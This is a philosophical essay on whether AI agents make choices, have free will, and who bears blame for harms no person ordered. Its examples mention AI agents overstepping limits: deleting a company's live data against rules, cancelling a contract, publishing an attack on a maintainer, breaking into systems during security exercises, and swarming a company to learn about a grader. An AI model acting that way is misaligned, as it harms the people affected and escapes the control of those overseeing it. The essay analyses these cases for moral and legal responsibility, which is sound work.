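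- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes these conditions from everyday and legal practice. A judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker asks whether the person had ordinary powers of choice and control, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or had shaped his own character from birth.

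List judges whether a machine has those powers by asking how best to explain its behaviour. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by assigning it beliefs and desires. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but doesn't create it.

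An explanation in List's style is that the purchasing agent selected the seller at $390 because it had the goal of buying paper cheaply, represented the prices of several sellers, and took the lowest. That goal and those representations had causal control over the selection only if the agent would not have selected this seller without them and, with them, would also have selected it in similar circumstances. One test would be to rerun the agent with the price raised to $520, but a more direct test would change the model's internal representation of the price while leaving the input alone.

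One objection to assigning beliefs to a language model is that it only produces words that fit the statistics of its training data, and may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. In reply, List argues that accurate internal representations of the world could develop because they help with prediction, even though belief is not part of the training target. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed stable across different prompts. They also identified individual neurons that tracked where or when something was. This is good evidence of representation in those cases, but a model can represent a city's location without having a stable goal.

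#### Determinism and unpredictability

The weights and the input determine the scores, and the scores and the random number determine the word. If everything the computer does follows from its previous state, it is hard to see how the agent could have done anything else. Almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Some compatibilists drop the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, but List keeps it, so he has to explain how a deterministic system could meet it.

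List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the exact state of every circuit, only one next step may be possible. The description "it wants cheap paper and has found three sellers" is coarser and fits a vast number of exact states, some of which lead to one seller and some to another. More than one option is therefore open at the level of beliefs and goals, even if only one is open at the level of circuits. List places human choice at the higher level too, since economists and historians explain people's actions by their options and goals rather than by the state of each neuron.

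A critic could say that the extra possibilities only reflect missing information. A tossed coin could land either way under the description "a fair toss", but the exact forces allow only one result, and nobody thinks the coin chooses. List's levels alone don't distinguish the agent from the coin. His other two conditions have to do that, and they can, because attributing goals to the coin doesn't help explain how it lands. Philosophers who think freedom requires a physically open future will still reject his answer, but if human brains are deterministic, they will have to reject it for humans too.

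List's account doesn't require choices to be unpredictable. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks, and friends who know this can predict his order at every restaurant, but he still chooses it. Turing wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. That outsiders couldn't predict its replies is no reason to think the program made choices. Similarly, raising a model's temperature makes it less predictable but no freer.

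#### Chess computers and great apes

List's conditions seem to imply that a simple chess program has free will, because it evaluates every legal move and plays the one that scores best. He avoids this conclusion by requiring that an explanation in terms of choice be clearly better than any other. The program can be described more simply as a fixed function from each position to the next, so calling it an agent adds nothing to the explanation. He adds that if a system is too complex to describe this way in practice, people have the same grounds for attributing free will to it as to humans.

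The appeal to practical infeasibility is the weakest part of List's account. What is infeasible depends on the investigators' tools, and a machine shouldn't lose its free will because someone invents a better way to read its weights. List would do better to rely on causal control. If changing an agent's goals systematically changes its actions, that remains true however well people understand its circuits.

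He also says that free will comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness. An agent that acts only when prompted can have free will during the task, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. But he says moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes probably meet his three conditions for free will, but people don't hold them morally responsible because they largely lack that capacity. So even if the purchasing agent chose to cancel the contract, that alone would not make it blameworthy.

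### Martela's claim about present agents

List sets out criteria without claiming that any existing system meets them. Martela (2025) does make that claim in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, arguing that agents built on language models have "functional free will". By his definition, an agent has this if people can't understand or predict its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He doesn't claim that these agents are conscious or have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

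One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. According to the review article *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, Voyager refines a library of skills through experiments it selects itself. The other is Spitenik, an assassin drone that Martela made up. Spitenik can illustrate his conditions, but it is not evidence about real machines because it is imaginary. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, a statement about the study, Martela says that the two cases apply broadly to current agents that use language models.

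Voyager supports part of this. Its experiments make more sense as attempts to acquire skills than as a list of token scores, and an observer who knows what it is trying to build can predict much of what it will do. Martela's claim that intentions are the only viable explanation is harder to support, since an engineer could predict much of a simpler agent's behaviour from its prompts and procedures without crediting it with intentions. List also dislikes the contrast between functional and physical free will because it suggests that the functional kind is inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so machines are not missing a better, physical kind.

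The Aalto statement suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. Martela is more careful, saying that free will is one condition of moral responsibility but not a sufficient one. He also says that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it, which makes developers more important to how an agent behaves.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

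Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that today's language models lack free will and can't be morally responsible. His premise is that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action that others can ask him to defend or disown, while someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has not. This premise is widely accepted, and it fits well with List's view that responsibility requires more than free will.

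Keshet's next premise is that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Intentionality means being about something, and it is intrinsic if the meaning exists for the thinker and not only for observers. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading makes it faulty but not mistaken. Self-attributed action means being able to regard what one does as one's own.

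Much of the dispute depends on this premise. Functionalists believe that a state counts as a belief because of the part it plays in causing behaviour. On their view, an internal state that tracks prices, guides purchases and changes after an error may already be a belief about prices. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but functionalists can also appeal to what happens between input and output, and Keshet doesn't say what kind of internal organisation, if any, would show that the states have meaning for the system.

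The third premise identifies commitment-bearing agency with the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. Keshet's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this premise. If responsibility requires commitment, commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, and models lack these, then models aren't responsible, whatever free will is. The premise does separate his view of free will from List's. Both hold that free will isn't a matter of randomness, but List doesn't require an agent to own its actions or find meaning in its own states, so a machine could have free will in List's sense without having it in Keshet's.

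Keshet's fourth premise is that transformers, the type of model behind most current language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. He relies partly on two older arguments. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could acquire meaning if they are defined only by other symbols, as in a dictionary for a language the reader doesn't know. Many models now process images and sound as well as text, but Keshet answers that their connection to the world is still limited, because text tends to dominate what they produce. However, a programming agent that runs its code, reads an error message and fixes the fault is also responding to something outside its training text, so its contact with the world may be limited but isn't absent.

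He is more persuasive about commitment. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can hold them to what they said last week. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but without a memory it carries nothing into the next one. This is good evidence that a model without memory lacks lasting commitments, but weaker evidence about an agent that keeps notes for months and acts on them.

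Keshet is also right that sampling is not choosing. If the software writes "ask" because of a random draw, the draw was not a reason to ask. But the same model can run with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, and people will still disagree about whether it chooses. If a model makes choices at all, it makes them while calculating the scores, where the contents of the invoice affect the result. Keshet's point refutes the view that freedom lies in the randomness, but neither List nor Martela holds that view.

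Some models write out several possible solutions and compare them before answering. Keshet calls this statistical selection rather than deliberation, because the same mechanism produces every token. But that isn't enough to rule out deliberation, since the same kinds of nerve cell are at work whether a person is deliberating or daydreaming. Keshet also accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. He therefore needs to show that this particular mechanism can't weigh reasons.

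### Does sampling play a part in training?

Keshet writes that sampling "is not used during training and is applied only at inference", meaning when people use the finished model. This is accurate for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. The training procedure gives the model the real preceding tokens and adjusts its weights to make the real next token more likely. This doesn't require a random draw from the model's own probabilities.

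It isn't accurate for reinforcement learning, which usually comes later. The article *Interrogating artificial agency* notes that ChatGPT's training for conversation included reinforcement learning with human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. It typically produces them by sampling, a person or program rates them, and the procedure makes the highly rated ones more likely.

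A simple form of the method shows this in the invoice example. Suppose the model samples "ask", despite its probability of only 0.09, and the answer gets a reward of 1. The procedure raises the score of the sampled word by 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other score by that word's probability. The scores for "approve", "refuse" and "ask" go from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and the probability of "ask" rises from 0.09 to about 0.30. Real training changes the weights instead of the scores, and in much smaller steps. Even so, it can lead the model to regularly choose a word that it first sampled by chance and would never have tried under greedy decoding.

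The error doesn't defeat Keshet's argument that models lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action, because a model could learn from sampled answers and still lack both. But it weakens one of his supporting points, that the training target contains only statistical regularities of language. If the reward depends on whether a program runs or a sum is correct, training also favours getting things right. Keshet could reply that rewarding success doesn't make it matter to the model, and experiments on the scores couldn't disprove that.

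Whether the purchasing agent chose the $390 seller therefore depends on what it means to select an option for reasons. If it is enough that the price made the difference and would have done so in similar cases, rerunning the task can show that an agent chose, and on current evidence many agents would probably pass this test on simple tasks. If the agent must also recognise the price as a reason and regard the decision as its own, the question remains unsettled because there is no agreed way to test for this.

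### Does it matter who supplied the dispositions?

Even a machine that responds to reasons does so because of how people designed and trained it. Ada Lovelace raised an early form of this objection in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

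Turing's best-known reply is that machines often surprised him. He thought people overlook this because they assume that knowing a set of facts means immediately seeing all their consequences. Surprise shows that programmers don't foresee everything, but it doesn't show that the machine originated anything, since a storm can also surprise a forecaster. His remarks on learning are a better answer. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with signals for reward and punishment, and predicted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. It would then be strange to insist that the machine did only what its teacher knew how to order. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed planted by teaching.

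Turing's reply is effective against the claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The scores in the invoice example are a counterexample, since nobody knew how to write them. But his reply doesn't answer an objection based on where the machine's rules came from, regardless of whether anyone understood them.

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew (2014) proposes a criterion for ruling out moral agency. Hew argues that a mousetrap deserves no praise or blame because people supplied all the rules it follows. For any system, he asks what supplied its rules, where that supplier got its own rules, and so on. By his criterion, a system is not a moral agent if every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps.

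Machine learning doesn't free a machine from rules that people supplied. A learning program changes how it responds, but the part that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. Hew thought neural networks might eventually supply their own rules, but not if training by humans had determined their weights. Having machines build other machines doesn't help either. A mousetrap built by the last of a thousand generations of machines is still a mousetrap. To supply its own rules, a system would have to rewrite the mechanism that supplies them until people could trace none of it to a human.

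It is hard to explain why adult humans would meet this criterion if machines can't. Hew proposes that a woman in her right mind helps supply her own rules. But she revises those rules with a mind that came from her genes and upbringing, and her parents and teachers were outside humans. If revising rules with equipment that others provided is enough for her, it isn't obvious why it could never be enough for a machine. If it isn't enough, she may not meet the criterion either.

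Alfred Mele's zygote argument raises the same problem for humans. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) describes Mele's thought experiment, in which Diana, a being with extraordinary knowledge, lives in a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will perform a particular act that she wants. Ernie grows up sane, thoughtful and self-controlled, and performs the act because he judges it best. The argument's first premise is that Ernie is not free or morally responsible, because of how Diana made him. The second is that, in a deterministic universe, there is no relevant difference between Ernie and someone who began in the ordinary way. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is free. Mele doesn't endorse that conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

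Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, starts with an ordinary couple instead of Diana. They conceive Ernie by accident, and he grows up and acts just as Diana's Ernie does. If Fischer is right that this Ernie can be responsible, Ernie could still be responsible if his parents had wanted a child, or had even hoped he would perform that very act. Diana's intentions would then not matter either. Fischer claims only that the argument gives no reason to start with Diana instead of the parents, not that this proves Ernie responsible.

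Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is Diana's planning combined with determinism, ordinary people differ from him, because nobody planned their lives. If it is determinism alone, the argument assumes its conclusion.

We can ask the same question about machines. Hallman (2023) argues that AI would lack free will for the same reasons Ernie does, and that humans would lack it too if determinism is true of them. If determinism takes away Ernie's free will, machines are no less free than people in a deterministic world. If Diana's planning takes it away, it matters how much a machine's developers planned. The developer of the purchasing agent neither foresaw nor wanted the cancellation, whereas Diana knew and intended Ernie's act thirty years in advance. An agent that carries out a hidden instruction to cancel contracts would be much more like Ernie.

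In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous about what Ernie, whom she created, will do. If she had really given him the freedom to do otherwise, she should worry that he won't use it as she wants, so her calm suggests that she didn't. AI developers rarely have her confidence. They test models and restrict their permissions because they can't deduce what the models will do. Diana's complete control is therefore a poor picture of how people make AI agents, though the developers' worry doesn't prove that the models are free, since engineers worry about bridges too.

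Some critics of List accept that machines can be flexible in pursuing a goal but object that the goal came from someone else. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List's view, argues that his three conditions describe only "functional autonomy". It says that free will in a stronger sense would require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability depends on consciousness and on emotions such as guilt. Whether a machine can revise its goals is a better question than where they came from, because people can revise goals they inherited. The claim about emotions is less secure because it rests partly on studies of when ordinary people attribute free will, which are evidence about the concept people use rather than about what free will requires.

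The critique also warns that developers could use List's account as an excuse by claiming that the system decided and they did not. List's account doesn't support that excuse, because one party's choice doesn't cancel another's. Even if the purchasing agent chose to end the contract, the IT department still chose to give it a login that allowed it to do so.

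## Is anyone morally responsible for a step that no person set?

Whether anyone can be to blame for the paper contract's cancellation, which no person ordered, depends on what blame requires. Philosophers usually name two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently in a way that affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what might follow, or that her ignorance was her own fault. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug mislabelled at the factory lacks knowledge. Neither is to blame, unless the driver had skipped the car's inspections or the nurse had ignored a broken seal.

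*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a simple way these conditions divide blame for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator has control because he knows what the product will do, either from a manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge. Some losses are nobody's fault, and society bears the cost. An example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

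### The argument for a gap

In Matthias's next version of the example, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how difficult each stretch was, and it falls into a hole because of what it has learned. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle gained the experience behind its decision only after it left Earth. Matthias makes the same point about a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, and about a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use must make errors, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, because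 simpler programs can't do the same work.

Current AI agents fit this description only partly, since a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. But an agent can keep notes and act on them later, and developers can't foresee everything an agent will do, even when its weights are fixed.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be guilty if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It made no targeting error. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. Even if they did not, a machine that learns can make decisions that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those decisions to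 blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point blaming him becomes unfair. The remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that anyone morally responsible must be punishable, and that punishment must cause suffering that could move other people to sympathy. Nobody knows how to make a machine suffer in this way. If someone built one that could, it would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as serious as losing a soldier.

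Put together, the argument runs:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. Some machines take steps that their makers and users can neither control nor predict.
3. So the makers and users are not morally responsible for the harm those steps cause.
4. The machine is not morally responsible either, because it is not a fit target of blame or punishment.
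5. So nobody is morally responsible, even when the harm is of a kind that calls for blame.

Sparrow adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for the people killed. He accepts that occasionally no one is to blame for an accident, but he doesn't accept a weapon that typically kills without anyone being to blame. He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons of this kind.

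Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to free its commander from blame and still not be responsible itself. He compares such a machine to a child soldier. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it.

### Agent or tool?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that there is a middle ground between a machine that is a moral agent and one that is not. On this view, if a weapon is not a moral agent, the people behind it are to blame to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears blame in proportion to its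 autonomy.

Robillard's account of tools is persuasive, but children are a counterexample to his account of agents. A six-year-old with a gun acts for reasons but isn't to blame for murder. Children are also a problem for Sparrow, who assumes that when an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for the act. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, points out that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who armed the child. Others can share responsibility even when the agent is a fully autonomous adult. A bank manager who knowingly puts a thief in charge of the vault shares the blame for the theft.

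Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that technical progress alone will not produce a responsibility gap. People would have to decide both to release machines that nobody understands or controls and to accept that nobody answers for them. Society could release such machines and still hold someone responsible. The public already expects engineers to answer for their designs, partly because engineers have promised to do so in their professional codes. Johnson also cites philosophers who reject the control condition, arguing that people sometimes answer for outcomes they couldn't control.

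Johnson's argument works for what she calls accountability, a duty to explain one's conduct to others and face the consequences. Societies can assign that duty as they like, but they can't make someone deserve blame by assigning it. If a country declared that the youngest engineer on each project must answer for every accident, it would often punish someone who didn't deserve it. Sparrow has the same worry about holding officers responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace such disagreements to an older dispute in the theory of responsibility, over whether the practice of holding people responsible comes before the facts about who is responsible, or the reverse. Readers who think the practice comes first will find Johnson's answer nearly complete.

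### Supervising a machine that does most of the work

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that some machines are agents of a sort. A self-driving car pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and obeys traffic rules. But somebody else picked the destination, and somebody can take over, stop the car or rewrite its software. Nyholm therefore sees the car as the junior partner in a collaboration. He compares it to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is to blame because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervises it.

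Nyholm thinks the hard part is usually working out which of the people behind a machine is most responsible. He suggests asking who can start and stop it, whose preferences its behaviour follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. He adds that unpredictability alone is not an excuse. If someone uses dangerous equipment run by a randomising program, and knows she can't predict it, she is to blame for the injuries it causes.

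The bank robbery is an easy case because the adult wants the bank robbed. An autonomous action is more like a case in which an adult sends a child to buy groceries and later learns that the child stole them. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew about the child and how closely she should have been watching. Supervision can also be impractical when a machine acts quickly. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data too fast for a supervisor to notice and intervene.

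Nyholm admits that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of their machines altogether. The Hugging Face break-in came close to that, but OpenAI's staff could have ended the run after the June alert. Supervision was possible but failed, which is a reason to blame the supervisors.

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots* (2020), De Jong's reply to Nyholm, concerns cases involving several people with no obvious shared project. For example, the purchasing agent's developer and the office manager have never met and want different things. Nyholm had already noticed the difficulty with a car whose owner sets the destination while the manufacturer determines how it drives, but he left open how to divide the blame between them.

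### Controlling an outcome without controlling each step

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. His claim covers only commanders who have a real choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm and holding it back doesn't. Such a commander controls whether anyone is in danger, even if the weapon selects the target. Similarly, a dog owner decides whether to let her dog loose in a playground, though she doesn't direct each bite. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about Sparrow's commander, who could have left the weapon switched off.

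This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that blame requires control over every step. However, being able to prevent something only by never starting it is a very weak form of control. The parents of a murderer could have prevented the murder by not having children, and nobody blames them for it. Unlike the dog owner, they had no particular reason to expect the harm. When the control condition is this easy to meet, blame depends almost entirely on the knowledge condition.

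Himmelreich's restriction also matters in practice, because a junior officer ordered to switch on a weapon may not have a real choice, and the superior who gave the order is then to blame. An employee whose company tells her to use an AI agent for all her purchases is in a similar position.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons feared that armies would keep a person somewhere in the process to press a button and call this human control, so they demanded "meaningful" human control, though they did not define it very precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable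 to at least one person involved in design or operation who can understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

The purchasing agent fails the tracking condition. The company wanted cheap paper to save money, and the same reason counts against paying the cancellation fee. The agent responded to the price of the paper but not to the fee. An investigator could look for the cause by rerunning the task with the fee in large type on the cancellation page. If the agent stops cancelling, it was responsive to the company's reasons but lacked a fact. If it cancels as often as before, it isn't tracking those reasons.

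Tracing can fail even when people made every decision about the system's design. Suppose one employee created the supplier login years ago without knowing that an AI agent would use it, and another installed the agent without knowing that the login could cancel contracts. Each did something ordinary, and neither was in a position to know what the combination could do. Tracing then has to continue to whoever was responsible for checking how the parts worked together, if anyone at the company was.

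These conditions don't require anyone to approve each step. A well-designed system could meet both while running unattended, and a manager who clicks yes without reading does little to help meet either. This makes them a better standard than keeping a human in the loop. But they don't specify whose reasons the system should track when developer, deployer and user disagree. They are also a standard for building systems, so showing that someone is to blame when a system doesn't meet it requires a further argument. One such argument is that deploying a system without meaningful control is itself a fault.

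Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, concludes that current AI leaves no gap in culpability but leaves gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, meaning the duty to prevent harm. If that is right, the people behind a machine may deserve blame and still be unable to explain to its victims what happened.

### Blame for an earlier decision

A man with epilepsy knows that he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the collision, but few people would excuse him, because he had control when he decided to drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses this example to argue that losing control of a machine doesn't remove responsibility for its errors. The commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know when or where it will kill a civilian,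 but he knows, or should know, that it might. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, though it is the main issue for those who trace blame to an earlier decision.

The method depends on how specific the foresight has to be. The sensible requirement is foresight of the kind of harm that a careful person in the same role would have guarded against. Knowing that something could go wrong isn't enough for blame, because that is true of almost any activity. Requiring foresight of the exact event would excuse almost everyone, since no one predicted that hundreds of agents would attack a company to learn about a grader. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had no reason to think of Matplotlib's maintainers in particular, but he did have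 reason to think that an agent told to hold strong opinions and not back down might publish something unfair about somebody. The Cambridge chapter accepts that a gap can remain when the consequences were unforeseeable.

Luck causes a further difficulty. Suppose 1,000 companies give the same agent the same access, and each runs a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident this year. On average, one of them will have an accident. If taking the risk was careless, that company was no more careless than the rest. Nyholm reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make this argument about the users of automated cars. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. One reply is that a careless company that causes a death has more to answer for than one that doesn't, just as people judge a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who gets home safely. Philosophers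 disagree about whether that harsher judgement is fair.

The risk may also have been reasonable. If the agent is useful, the tests are thorough and the precautions are good, none of the 1,000 companies is at fault, even though one of them will probably have an accident. Tracing that accident back would lead to a blameless decision.

### From intention to carelessness

A person who knowingly specifies or approves a harmful step can be at fault for intending it. As people set fewer of the steps, any fault of theirs must lie in how they described the goal, what access they gave the machine, or how they supervised its work.

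| Case | What people set | Where the fault can lie |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The break-ins and the moves between main stages | Intending the break-ins |
| Attack on Shambaugh | A broad goal and a combative personality | A careless description of the job, and little supervision |
| PocketOS deletion | A routine task, with rules against the harmful step | Careless access, through a credential that could delete live data |
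| Hugging Face break-in | Security exercises, with one permitted method for each | Careless supervision after the June alert |
| Matthias's lift | A system that learns to shorten waiting times | Possibly nowhere, if the maker gave fair warning |

An instruction or approval can show that someone intended a step. To show carelessness, an investigator has to establish what a careful person in that role would have known and done. Relevant evidence includes earlier test results, ignored warnings and how burdensome a precaution would have been. Courts apply much the same test in negligence cases.

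Someone who sets fewer steps doesn't always deserve less blame. A hospital that puts an untested agent in charge of its drug orders and stops checking them has set none of the orders, but it has behaved worse than an office manager who approves one bad purchase. If intending the step were the only fault, people could escape blame by delegating as much as possible and asking no questions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns of this temptation in the military, where leaders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation" and see a killing as something a procedure authorised. Robillard similarly fears that talk of a responsibility gap discourages designers from examining their own part in a harm.

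Still, intending a harm is usually much worse than failing to prevent it. Poisoning a patient is murder, while forgetting to lock the medicine cupboard is a lapse, even if a patient dies as a result. So a machine can do harm that is far more serious than any person's fault in causing it.

### When many agents take part

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to blame any one individual for what an AI agent does, because no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control over it. This is true, but people with partial control can each still be at fault.

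The Cambridge chapter illustrates the difference with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to determine who was responsible for what, and to what degree. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In a true responsibility gap, no one would be to blame even if all the facts were known.

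Chains of AI agents make the many-hands problem worse. *Agents of Chaos* describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) thinks investigators will occasionally find a single culprit but more often have to settle for a compromise among several parties. Different people may own the parts of a system without any of them directly determining its behaviour, and its effective design changes with each request.

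Burgess proposes a "Downstream Principle" for such cases, which makes whoever receives an offer or a recommendation responsible for deciding whether to use it. If a language model recommends deleting a file, the agent software that accepts the recommendation is responsible for acting on it. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user for using the whole chain. The principle helps identify where a harmful step could have been stopped. It is a less reliable guide to blame, since software that passes on a command is not an appropriate target of blame, and the office manager had no way to inspect the chain she was using. Burgess's remarks on negligence are more useful. A company that ran its agents under careless rules about what to accept from others can be to blame even when no one can reconstruct which message started the trouble.

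When a group decides by vote, it can seem that nobody is responsible for the result. Suppose three companies' agents decide by majority whether to release a payment, and all three approve a fraudulent one. No company could have stopped the payment by changing its own agent's vote, because the other two votes were enough. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, nobody is responsible. If the vote had been two to one, each company in the majority could have stopped the payment, so both would be responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses a related formal result that only a dictatorship, in which one party decides, can rule out both kinds of case. Any other group procedure allows either gaps, where nobody is responsible, or divided responsibility, where more than one party is.

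The result applies to committees of people as much as to machines, and it depends on a strict test of responsibility that most people don't accept. When three members of a gang all vote to kill someone, each is to blame, and none of them is excused because the other two would have outvoted him. Each person's blame doesn't shrink as more people share it, though each person's sense of it may. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", which can happen even when many people are to blame.

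### The retribution gap

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a different kind of gap, the retribution gap. As Nyholm summarises it, when a person or a robot harms somebody, people tend to want to punish an individual for it. But a robot can't be a fitting target, and no human may be fully responsible for what the robot did. This leaves a strong desire to punish and nobody who deserves the punishment. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher locates two breaks in the usual chain of blame. One is between the robot and the crime, because the robot is not a proper subject of responsibility. The other is between the commander and the crime, because the robot did something that the commander didn't foresee or authorise.

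The replies to Matthias and Sparrow are less effective against this version than against theirs, because it doesn't require that everyone be blameless. Suppose a hospital's agent withholds a drug because a technician made a small mistake with its permissions, and a patient dies. Tracing leads to the technician, who deserves a reprimand. The family may want someone punished as if for a killing, but nobody involved deserves that. Nyholm's account of supervision leaves less room for such cases, as he says, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) cites Danaher for the worry that these gaps will lead to scapegoating and even vigilantism. Experiments can test how strongly people want to punish someone for a machine's actions.

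Human carelessness already produces a similar mismatch, as when a driver glances at his phone and kills a child. But the child's family can at least direct their anger at the driver. When a machine does harm that looks deliberate, no human committed the act.

Daniel Tigard argues the opposite case in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) says that sceptics of the gap consider moral institutions flexible enough to deal with new technologies. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls these sceptics "deflationists" and credits Tigard with a corrective form of responsibility, which concerns what people should do next.

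The Cambridge chapter gives the most detailed argument that a responsibility gap would do little damage. It discusses two purposes of holding people responsible. One is to prevent the same thing from happening again, which an engineer can often do by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a society can also do in other ways, such as a funeral.

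The point about prevention is only partly right. A repair stops one error from recurring, but the prospect of blame makes people careful before the first accident. This is a reason to keep blaming carelessness, but not to punish people who took proper care. The funeral example is weaker, since people can honour the dead without claiming that anyone wronged them. Punishment condemns a wrong, so if nobody did wrong, it has nothing to condemn. The family's anger would then be natural, like anger at a storm, but nobody would deserve it. On this view the retribution gap is a real danger, because people may act on that anger and punish a scapegoat, but leaving the gap unfilled is not an injustice.

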